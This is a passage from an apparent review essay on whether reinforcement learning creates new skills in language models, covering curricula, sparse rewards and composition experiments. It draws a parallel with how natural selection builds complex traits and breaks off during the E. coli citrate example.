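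Theoretical work has considered two kinds of curriculum. One gradually lengthens the reasoning that a task requires. The other starts by giving the model most of a correct solution and removes more of it at each stage. The framework covers parity problems, which are almost impossible to learn from outcomes alone when the hidden subset of switches is large. A curriculum could first reward the parity of one switch in the subset, then of two, and so on, but designing those stages requires knowing part of the answer. Similarly, the second kind of curriculum needs correct solutions to cut short. Both can keep the training required from growing exponentially, but only by supplying information that the final reward doesn't contain.

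A curriculum matters much less when the original reward already gives useful feedback. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, studied a far simpler learner that chooses one number and tries to hit a target. If its reward improves steadily as it gets closer, doubling the starting distance adds only a fixed amount to the learning time. If it gets an appreciable reward only near the target, the time grows roughly as

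$$\frac{e^{D^2/2}}{D^2}$$

where $D$ is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. Going from $D=3$ to $D=6$ then makes learning take roughly 100,000 times as long. When effort also has a cost, the learner may settle on doing almost nothing, since it saves effort and rarely sees the reward for trying. An easier starting task can prevent this. The learner isn't a language model, but the result suggests that the large advantage of curricula comes from scarce rewards and is not peculiar to transformers or to written reasoning.

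### What the theorems have in common, and what they leave out

In all these results, progress depends on whether something short of a complete solution affects the reward. With a process reward, the model gets credit for each correct beginning. In the favourable case that Barzilai and colleagues describe, each correct step makes final success more likely, and in a curriculum, the shorter tasks have their own rewards. When partial progress affects the reward in one of these ways, training can teach the model to reliably produce a long solution that the base model would practically never have produced. Otherwise, the model has to find a complete solution by chance, and the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the solution's length.

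The base-model barrier and the implicit curriculum are compatible because they concern different tasks, although both involve outcome rewards and responses that are exponentially rare at the start. The barrier is a worst-case result, so it covers sets of prompts in which practice on some does little for the others. Yu Huang and colleagues chose tasks that all depend on one look-up mechanism, so practice on any short task improves the mechanism that the long ones need. The important question for real training is therefore how much hard problems share with easier ones, which cannot be determined from either theorem.

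Two simplifications make the barrier look higher than it would be in practice. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu allow only one correct response per prompt, but an acceptable solution to a real problem can be worded in an enormous number of ways. Their exponential scaling also applies when the base model is close to random guessing, and a model trained on a vast body of text seldom is. Even when its answer is wrong, it may still produce grammatical sentences, valid algebra and sensible first steps.

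Other simplifications make learning look easier. The checkers never make mistakes, and some proofs use exact gradients. In Yu Huang and colleagues' setting, harder tasks differ from easier ones only in length, whereas a harder mathematics problem may need an idea that never comes up in the easier ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover tasks that need rarer skills or reasoning that involves planning and search.

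The most serious limitation is that all of these models fix the basic skills, or the features behind them, before training begins. In the linear models, training can only reweight existing features. Barzilai and colleagues justify this by pointing out that fine-tuning a large network with small steps often has much the same effect. That is a reasonable approximation for a short run, but there is less reason to trust it for thousands of updates that alter every layer. Their model also starts with all the skills it needs, and the one-layer transformer starts out already able to make each individual move perfectly. The theorems therefore show how outcome rewards can teach a network to combine skills into procedures it could not previously carry out, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning can create a basic skill that the network lacks.

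## Experiments on tasks designed to be new to the model

To find out what reinforcement learning adds to a model, researchers have to know what the model could already do. They can't be sure of this with ordinary mathematics or programming problems, because the pre-training text is vast, often secret, and may contain questions similar to any test question. Several groups have therefore invented their own tasks. They have taught models functions with meaningless names, set puzzles in a new programming language, and trained small models from scratch on text they generated themselves. They can then withhold a single skill, or change only the reward, and train again.

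### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the experiment with two functions $f$ and $g$, which Qu treats as the clearest case of composition. They hypothesize that once a model has learned a task's basic skills by predicting text, reinforcement learning with the right incentive can teach it to combine them.

The experiment used 25 functions that each change a string of characters in a fixed way. For example, func_16 deletes repeated neighbours, so "aabb" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each character between angle marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aabb" gives «a»«b». The opposite order gives «a»«a»«b»«b», because the marks separate the repeated characters before func_16 can delete them. A model that knows both functions perfectly can therefore still get the combination wrong if it misreads the order in which they are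 nested.

In the first stage of training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was given the definitions of all 25 functions and worked through examples that each used one function. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on them, so it had to apply a function such as func_16 from its name alone. This fine-tuned model served as the base model for the second stage, in which the prompts contained only function names and inputs, and GRPO rewarded correct final strings. The researchers trained the model on combinations of one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

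Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy on unseen combinations of three from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90% but left it below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same pairs brought accuracy on unseen pairs to only 15%, compared with 64% after reinforcement learning, and accuracy on combinations of three never exceeded 2.6%. One difference between the methods is that GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, makes failed attempts less likely, whereas this kind of fine-tuning trains only on correct solutions.

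With many attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model on single functions and pairs, as base models did in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues, like Qu, attribute the earlier findings that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities to the choice of test problems.

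The growing lead is good evidence of wider practical support but, as in the earlier comparisons, it doesn't rule out strong sharpening. If training raised a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the lead would grow from 0.1 percentage points with one attempt to 63 with 1,024 attempts.

The model's mistakes also changed in kind. The researchers used another language model to classify its answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, often by working out only one function, and over a third misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining mistakes were errors in working out a single function.

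Some of the new skill carried over to the number game Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic arithmetic, but had no reinforcement learning on the game, solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same string training but no prior training for Countdown failed completely.

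Llama's original training data must have included many nested function calls in ordinary computer code. The first stage then trained it only on single functions, and afterwards it often answered nested problems as if they had one function. Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from restoring a behavior that this fine-tuning had suppressed. The change in practical support would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of a skill that the original Llama lacked.

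### Practising the parts and practising the whole

Practice on single functions also fails outside string tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on atomic and compound tasks involving data structures, the arrangements such as lists and trees in which programs store information. An atomic task requires one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] when positions are counted from zero. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The reward depended only on the final state.

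Models were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on problems of length up to 30. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but gave little or no improvement on sequences of them. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on sequences and was about as effective for single operations. The pattern held across three model families and was strongest for a kind of tree whose construction requires combining results from separate branches. On these trees, every model performed single steps almost perfectly, but the score of the model trained only on single steps soon fell to near zero as the trees grew.

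He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failing a task of $T$ steps:

$$P(\text{failure})\le C_T\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single-step practice problems. $C_T$ is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the number of times a situation arises in a correct run of the long task to its share of the practice problems. Suppose one situation makes up 1% of practice problems but arises on ten of the twenty steps in a long task. A model that always fails in that situation, and only there, has a practice error of 1% but will never complete the long task. The ratio is $10/0.01$, or 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

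Supervised fine-tuning on written-out solutions worked well for sequences of the lengths in the training data, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. It fell less with reinforcement learning. A small trial on real tool use gave a similar result to the main experiment. Training on requests that needed one function call did not transfer well to requests that needed several.

Motwani and colleagues, whose model did much worse on chained word problems than on single ones, also trained it on chains. Each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and only the last answer earned a reward. The 3-billion-parameter model started with single problems, then moved to chains of two, and so on up to five. Its accuracy on single problems rose by only 3 percentage points, which would add about 5 points on chains of two if errors were independent. Accuracy on those chains actually rose from 35% to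 59%, so most of the gain came from handling the connection between problems.

The curriculum also helped on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, and the trained model still outperformed the base model at 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems did not produce this advantage. Some of the improvement transferred to other tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or about one and a half extra problems out of 30. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles doubled, but performance on geometry fell slightly.

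With the same amount of compute, training only on chains of five did not help on chains of that length. Training on a random mixture of all five lengths did even worse, and accuracy on chains of two fell from 35% to 13%. This is surprising, given the theory and experiments in which mixed lengths let a model progress from short tasks to long ones. A fall that large suggests the run damaged the model, so this result is weak evidence against mixtures in general.

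### Getting a first success

Practice on combinations helps only if some attempts earn more reward than others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that a model never solved and tried to start the learning by other means. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots, each carrying a tape of coloured symbols. In their text version, a program has two kinds of instruction. Pullers remove a symbol from the front of the tape and choose the next step based on its colour, and painters add a symbol to the end.

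In the main experiment, the model had to design factories that accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The prompt explained the language but gave no strategy for using it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 test problems. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its average success rate is about one in 4,300.

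The model made no progress when rewarded only for programs that passed every test. Rewarding it for the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with hardly any complete solutions. One likely reason is that partial credit can be easy to earn. A factory that accepts every robot, for example, passes every test on which acceptance is correct. When Sun and colleagues used partial credit first and then switched to the stricter reward, the model eventually learned. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term first used for networks that memorise their training examples and begin to generalise only much later.

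The model may still have had some successes to learn from during the plateau. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. A success rate of one in a thousand would be invisible on most graphs but would produce about 350 successes over 450 steps. The warm-up may only have raised the success rate from practically zero to around that level.

Easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if they called for a similar method. After some basic puzzles, one version of the model practised recognising colour patterns and then mastered the target problems. Another practised puzzles of about the same difficulty that involved treating colours as digits and comparing numbers, but it made little progress on the target problems. Partial credit wasn't enough on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the share of tests passed rose a little but the model never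 produced a complete solution.

Prakash and Buvanesh also found that related practice matters. In their path-finding puzzles, adding five-branch puzzles to the training let a small model learn ten-branch ones. Four reinforcement-learning methods, including one that encouraged varied attempts, failed when the model trained on the ten-branch puzzles alone, although all four worked on much smaller puzzles, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. Training on only the five-branch puzzles raised success on the ten-branch ones from zero to around 65%, and training on an equal mixture of the two sizes raised it to about 85%.

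They then used these two successful models to score the steps of a model that was still failing. At least half of its steps now received a non-zero score, but it never learned the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. A score for each step helps only if it favours steps the model can build on, and Prakash and Buvanesh think the successful models' way of solving the puzzle was too different from anything the failing model did. But Setlur and Kumar, Carnegie Mellon University researchers who helped develop the scoring method, report in a blog post that it solved many mathematics problems that a fine-tuned model had failed in 256 attempts.

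*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compares outcome rewards with partial credit on two tasks. The first was to produce a particular film quotation, which a model did 0.5% of the time before training. This rose to 10% when only the exact quotation earned a reward, and to nearly 50% when the reward was higher for fewer wrong characters. The second was a single AIME problem, which a model with 7 billion parameters initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 10%, while training with credit for five steps of a known solution raised it to 92%.

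The starting rates are too high to justify the researchers' conclusion that a good enough dense reward can teach behaviour with almost no support in the base model. With a success rate of 3.9%, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so this is sharpening by the usual test. It also isn't clear that the outcome reward had to fail, because another model started at 3.5% and learned the quotation almost perfectly from an outcome reward. When the researchers first trained the mathematics model to avoid the correct answer, it scored zero in 128 attempts. After training with partial credit, it earned more credit for intermediate steps but still scored zero.

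### What pre-training has to supply

The base models in the experiments above were pretrained on huge amounts of unknown text. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, which needed between two and ten operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

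They then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. On problems with up to ten operations, it improved accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored close to zero. The gains disappeared if the training problems were already familiar or much too hard. GRPO therefore produced either sharpening or wider coverage in the same small model, depending on the difficulty of the training problems.

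A second experiment varied the model's pre-training data. The data included long and short problems in one setting, but any problems in the other setting had only two operations. The settings differ in wording, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, but use the same arithmetic. Reinforcement learning then used problems of up to 20 operations in both settings. The model did not learn to solve problems in the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve them, even those with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "cannot synthesize capabilities from a void".

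The results support the claim for this model and this amount of training, but 1% is more than a trace amount. If the share refers to tokens, it is about 100 million tokens of simple examples, and 10 million were too few. The missing ability was also quite basic, since a model that has never seen a setting must learn the setting's vocabulary as well as how to reason about it.

Reinforcement learning can work better after an intermediate stage of more text prediction, which developers call mid-training. With the same total computing, the researchers got better results on the longest problems by first training the model to predict solutions with 11 to 14 operations than by using reinforcement learning alone. Adding a process reward to the outcome reward also improved results by 4% to 5% when the model had one attempt at each problem.

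### The conditions for success

Most of these experiments compare a version of training that failed with one that worked:

| Study and task | Success before reinforcement learning | Reward | What failed or helped little | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, three nested functions | About 5% | Final string correct | Practice on single functions: near 0% | Practice on pairs: about 30% |
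| He and colleagues, sequences of operations | Fell steeply with length | Final state correct | Practice on single operations | Practice on sequences |
| Motwani and colleagues, chains of five problems | 3.6% | Last answer correct | Practice on single problems: 3.9% | Gradually longer chains: 9.8% |
| Sun and colleagues, finding a colour sequence | 0 in 128 attempts per problem | Tests passed | Credit for full success only: 0% | Partial credit, then full success only: nearly 100% |
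| Prakash and Buvanesh, ten-branch puzzles | 0% | Path correct | Large puzzles only: 0% | Adding five-branch puzzles: about 85% |
| Clay and colleagues, one AIME problem | 3.9% | Answer correct, or credit for steps | Credit for the answer only: 10% | Credit for steps: 92% |
| Zhang and colleagues, problems in a rare setting | Depended on pre-training | Answer correct | Setting makes up 0% to 0.1% of pre-training | Setting makes up at least 1% |

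These comparisons are better evidence about causes than comparisons between published models, because the researchers changed one part of the training and kept most of the rest the same. In the successful runs, the model could already perform the component skills, at least roughly. The training also encouraged it to combine them and rewarded results short of fully solving the hardest problems, such as a program that passed half the tests or a full solution to a smaller puzzle.

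Models do not always need to practise combinations. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Each training problem had one complication, such as gravity or a moving box. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems for several combinations it had not seen, compared with almost none before. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can put two parts of a simulation together without inventing a new line of reasoning. If so, the amount of practice a combination needs depends on how much its parts affect one another. Gravity and a moving box can be nearly separate pieces of code, whereas a nested function depends entirely on the output of the one inside it.

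### Whether a combination is a new capability

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they show a new capability. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that the training designs lead models towards known solutions, and describe the gains as "controlled extrapolation within a limited hypothesis space" (this is Yurun Yuan, not the Lifan Yuan of the string experiment). Their criticism of the designs is reasonable, because the researchers chose to train models on pairs and small graphs knowing that this would prepare them for triples and large graphs.

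But knowing the parts is often not enough to use them together. Programs in Manufactoria are built from pullers, which remove symbols from one end of a tape, and painters, which add symbols at the other. These two instructions can carry out any computation, given enough tape and a long enough program. If combining known parts could never count as a new capability, anyone who had read the two instructions would already be capable of writing every possible program. That standard is as unhelpful as saying that a base model has every ability because it gives no response a probability of exactly zero.

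Setlur and Kumar consider chaining the main way reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one, so a model that learns to repeatedly propose, check and revise an answer can solve problems it would fail at in a single pass. Longer chains succeed more often, so training reinforces them, even though the base model would almost never have produced them.

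The Countdown experiments of Park and colleagues help to separate the ability to write a form of expression from the ability to use it when a puzzle needs it. They removed every training puzzle built on the pattern $A/B+C$, together with its four-number extensions. The base model could write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with very many attempts. After reinforcement learning on other patterns, it used the removed pattern correctly, first with three numbers and then with four. Training never included the removed puzzles, so successes on them can't explain this, but the model may have had some indirect practice because many puzzles have more than one solution. For example, the numbers 4, 3 and 2 make 5 as $4+3-2$ but also as $4/2+3$.

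There is a fair case that composition produces new capabilities, meaning procedures that the model could not previously carry out within a realistic number of attempts. The sceptic's stronger argument is that these procedures work less well on problems unlike those practised in training. In the string experiment, accuracy roughly halved with each extra function beyond the practised length. Models that Park and colleagues trained on three and four numbers solved about 94% of four-number puzzles within 32 attempts, but only about 70% with five numbers and a little over 40% with six. The bouncing-ball model's accuracy stayed near zero on special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

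A curriculum can extend the reach of reinforcement learning, since each stage makes the next one easier to start. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on chains of up to three problems, its accuracy on chains of four rose from 6.7% to 15.6% before it had practised any chains of four. But the researchers had to supply the longer chains. None of these experiments shows a model progressing from simple skills to complex ones without suitable steps supplied by a person or an existing collection of tasks.

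Yuan and Xie's experiments suggest that part of the ceiling comes from how developers set up the training. Language models usually work from a growing record of everything they have done. Yuan and Xie instead gave the model an up-to-date description of the puzzle after each move. With Qwen3-4B and the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, success on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, was 76% with the description and 2.5% with the record. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, it was 75% and 0.2%. However, a separately trained model worked out the current position, so part of the gain came from giving the model a component skill it would otherwise have needed to learn.

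### Learning a component skill from nothing

None of these studies shows reinforcement learning giving a language model a component skill that it entirely lacked. When researchers left out a component skill, training usually failed. The string-trained model could not play Countdown without first learning the arithmetic, and the small models of Zhang and colleagues could not solve problems in a setting they had never seen. When He and colleagues tested their trained models on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as organising points in several dimensions, they found only modest improvements. The most surprising success was in Manufactoria, but that model already knew how to program, and its prompt included an explanation of both instructions.

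These failures do not prove that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model what it lacks. Most runs were short, the models were small, and few experiments tried to teach a missing component directly. Lifan Yuan and colleagues say their results show that basic skills are sufficient, not that they are strictly necessary. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach both the basic skills and their combinations.

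Whether reinforcement learning can create a skill from nothing is also hard to define precisely, because a skill can usually be divided into smaller ones. Suppose the researchers added a 26th function, never defined it, and rewarded only correct outputs. If the function reversed its input, the model would probably try reversal at some point, since it is a common operation, and would then learn a new name for a skill it already had. If the function did something very unusual, the model would have to build it from smaller operations, and an all-or-nothing reward might never indicate that it had found the first of them. Even then, every output would be a combination of tokens that the model can already produce. Learning a skill "from nothing" therefore means learning it when the model produces no useful partial version often enough for training to find and reward.

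As an example from outside language models, Yuan and Xie point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which developed strategies that were not in its programming or in any human games. Its network began with random settings rather than pretrained ones and learned by playing against itself. Many games have a winner even when both players move at random, so some moves do better than others from the start. A language model that is rewarded only for completing a long proof gets no such signal from random attempts.

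## How natural selection builds traits that need several changes

Biologists have worked on a similar problem since the nineteenth century. Natural selection spreads a trait only if it helps the organisms that have it to survive and reproduce now, so it can't preserve a part that will only be useful later. But an eye needs a light-sensitive surface, something to focus the light and nerves to carry the signal. If none of these helps without the others, it isn't obvious how they could all evolve in one animal.

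### Useful intermediates

In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin admitted that the idea of natural selection forming an eye seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree". He answered that eyes might form a long series from the simplest to the most complex, with "each grade being useful to its possessor". A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can detect a passing shadow. If the patch sinks into a pit, the animal can also tell roughly where the light comes from, and if the mouth of the pit narrows, a blurred image forms. Each of these eyes is a rewarded intermediate because it already raises fitness (the number of surviving offspring an organism can expect).

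Darwin also wrote that his theory "would absolutely break down" if some complex organ could not have formed through "numerous, successive, slight modifications", a sentence that Darwin Online shows unchanged in every edition. This test is hard to apply, because extinction has removed most intermediate forms and failing to think of a useful series of steps doesn't prove that none existed. But the test follows from his view, in the chapter *Difficulties on Theory*, that natural selection acts "solely by the preservation of profitable modifications".

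In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long the eye would take. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a dark layer and a transparent one, and worked out a route to an eye with a lens. The route consisted of 1,829 changes, each altering some length, width or protein density by 1% and each improving the image that the eye would form. They assumed that selection could shift a measurement by only 0.005% per generation, which gives

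$$n=\frac{1829\,\ln 1.01}{\ln 1.00005}\approx 364{,}000\ \text{generations}$$

For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than 400,000 years, a short time in the history of life.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work was a theoretical model, although people often describe it as a simulation. They chose the route and calculated how fast a population could follow it. Their result shows that time is not the obstacle when every small change helps, but it doesn't show that mutations would supply those changes. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports their estimate in a preliminary re-analysis, but notes that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. The model leaves out the nerve circuits an animal needs to use a sharper image, and it starts with light-sensitive cells already in place.

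### A complex function in digital organisms

Nobody can trace the mutations that led to a real eye. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by studying digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for the processing time they need to do so. Their software, Avida, let them trace a complex trait back to its origin one mutation at a time.

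Each run began with 3,600 identical copies of an ancestor that had 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Mutations could insert an instruction, delete one, or replace one with any of the 26 available. Each new organism replaced a neighbour or its parent, so organisms that copied themselves faster tended to spread. A run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

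Organisms received extra processing time for performing logical functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 where they differ. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001. An organism received no extra time for EQU unless all 32 bits were right. The only logical operation among the 26 instructions was "nand", which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five of these in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

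They also rewarded eight simpler functions. The reward doubled with each extra nand that a function needed, so the two simplest functions doubled an organism's processing speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. Then they ran the experiment again with some of the simpler functions unrewarded:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
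| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

With zero successes in 50 populations, the true success rate could be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), far below 46%. Populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned rewards, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the failures. Their programs tended to be shorter, though, which may have made EQU harder to reach, since programs in most lineages that evolved it had first grown longer.

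No single simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. In the 23 successful populations, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform four to eight of the eight simpler functions, but each one was missing from at least one parent. This explains why removing one or two rewards made little difference.

In the one lineage analysed in full, the first organism to perform EQU was 111 mutational steps from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The last step was a single mutation, but EQU depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. Someone who saw only the last step might think one mutation had created a complex function from nothing.

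The step just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half because it destroyed one of the simplest functions. Only two organisms ever had that damaged program, and one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU. When the researchers reversed the damaging mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared, so the harmful change had been necessary. In five of the 23 populations, the step before EQU was harmful, and in three of those it was necessary. So not every step has to help, but the harmful mutation in this lineage came after dozens of useful ones, and the lineage had to survive its effects for only one step.

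An obvious objection is that Lenski and colleagues chose a function built from parts that they also rewarded. They accept this description and reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly these conditions. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that selection can build complex traits from useful parts. But it doesn't show how often such a series of useful parts occurs in nature, and few natural mutations double an organism's rate of reproduction.

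### Crossing a fitness valley

A mutation's effect often depends on the organism's other mutations, a phenomenon geneticists call epistasis. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* gives the example of two amino acids that interact within a protein. Changing either one alone does harm, but changing both does not. When two changes are harmful separately but beneficial together, a fitness valley separates a population that has neither from the better form. The valley is the set of intermediate forms, which are less fit than both the starting form and the final one.

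A population can cross a valley in two ways. In a small population, the first mutation may spread to everyone by luck, even if it is slightly harmful, and the second can then arise in any member. This almost never happens in a large population, but the first mutation keeps reappearing in a few individuals, and one of their descendants may acquire the second before the family dies out. Yoh Iwasa, Franziska Michor and Martin Nowak analysed this second route in 2004 and called it stochastic tunnelling, because the population moves from one fit form to another without the intermediate ever becoming common.

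Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long tunnelling takes. Let $N$ be the population size, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ the rates of the first and second mutations, $\delta$ the fitness cost of having only the first, and $s$ the advantage of having both. The probability that a new single mutant has a descendant with both mutations whose own descendants take over the population is

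$$p_1=\frac{-\delta+\sqrt{\delta^2+4\mu_1 s}}{2}\;\approx\;\begin{cases}\sqrt{\mu_1 s} & \text{if } \delta \text{ is much smaller than } 2\sqrt{\mu_1 s}\\[2pt] \mu_1 s/\delta & \text{if } \delta \text{ is much larger}\end{cases}$$

Single mutants arise $N\mu_0$ times per generation, so the average wait is about

$$\tau\approx\frac{1}{N\mu_0\,p_1}$$

The formula applies to organisms that reproduce asexually and acquire the mutations in a fixed order. It requires $N\mu_0$ to be well below 1, so that successful families of single mutants don't overlap. The population must also be large enough for single mutants to stay rare, which for a neutral intermediate means $N$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

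The square root comes from how neutral mutations drift. Most families of neutral mutants die out within a few generations. About one in $T$ lasts for $T$ generations, and by then it typically has about $T$ members, so it has had roughly $T^2$ chances to produce the second mutation. Families that last about $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ generations will therefore probably succeed, and the chance of lasting that long is $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$.

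In a population of one million where each mutation has a rate of one in ten million, a new single mutant appears about once every ten generations. If single mutants are neutral and double mutants have a 5% advantage, each new single mutant has about a one in 14,000 chance of leading to a double mutant that spreads through the population, so the average wait is about 140,000 generations.

Now suppose the first mutation gives a 5% advantage by itself and the second adds another 5%. Even a beneficial mutant usually dies out by chance while it is rare, but with this advantage it has about a 5% chance of spreading. The first successful mutant arises after about 200 generations, and its descendants take about 220 more to make up most of the population. Almost every organism can then produce the second mutation, which takes about another 200 generations. The whole process takes a little over 600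 generations, less than 1/200 of the time needed when the first mutation is neutral.

The same formulas give the wait for harmful intermediates and, applied repeatedly, for valleys that take three mutations to cross:

| Intermediate forms | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|
| One, with a 5% advantage | About 600 |
| One, neutral | About 140,000 |
| One, with a 1% disadvantage | About 20 million |
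| Two, both neutral | About 4 million |
| Two, each with a 1% disadvantage | About 2 trillion |

An extra neutral step makes the wait only about 27 times as long, although a population of one million is barely large enough for the formula to apply in that case. When the intermediate forms are harmful, an extra step makes the wait 100,000 times as long, because each family of mutants is likely to die out before it produces the next mutation. This population will therefore almost never cross a wide fitness valley unless the intermediate forms are almost as fit as the starting form.

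Population size can matter as much as the depth of the valley. In a population of 1,000 with a neutral intermediate, the first mutation usually has to spread through the whole population by chance, and the wait is about ten million generations. In a population of ten billion, which a small flask of bacteria can hold, about a thousand new single mutants arise every generation. The simple formula no longer applies, but another from Weissman and colleagues gives a wait of around 560 generations. Microbes may therefore routinely evolve traits that are out of reach for a population of large animals.

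Weissman and colleagues also question the common assumption that populations nearly always adapt through mutations that help immediately. In the worked example, a particular pair of mutations with a neutral intermediate takes about 700 times as long to arise as a single mutation that is beneficial by itself. But there are far more possible pairs than single mutations. If there were more than 700 beneficial pairs for every beneficial single mutation, a pair would probably arise first. They cite evidence that this has happened in an influenza virus protein, but say that biologists know very little about how many beneficial pairs exist.

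### Few of the possible routes are open

Even when useful intermediates exist, a population may have to acquire mutations in a particular order. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together, the five make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to one drug. They can arise in 120 orders ($5\times4\times3\times2\times1$). In 102 of these, at least one step fails to increase resistance, because four of the five mutations help only when certain others are already present. Many of the remaining 18 orders are very unlikely to occur.

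So selection could build the resistant enzyme, but only if the mutations occurred in one of the right orders. The count uses a strict standard, because Weinreich and colleagues treated an order as closed if any step failed to raise resistance. A large population could sometimes get past such a step, and a mutation outside the five might offer a way around it. They studied only one enzyme and one drug, but they measured something Darwin's argument left open, which is how many series of useful intermediates lead to the same trait.

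### Old parts in new roles

An intermediate can be useful for a different purpose from the final trait, rather than as a weaker version of it. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word exaptation for a feature that now serves a role natural selection did not build it for. Feathers are a standard example. Dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, long before birds used them to fly. Similarly, some of the proteins in the lens of the eye also work as enzymes elsewhere in the body.

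This makes many more traits possible, because each part can evolve separately and for a different benefit. It also makes new traits harder to predict. A biologist who looked only for poor fliers among early dinosaurs would have missed the animals in which flight feathers were evolving.

The best-documented case comes from bacteria in a laboratory. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, 2011) describes an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli*. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which the species normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. None of the populations evolved the ability to do so for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each, according to an abstract reprinted in Discover's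 *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. One population evolved the ability after about 31,500 generations.

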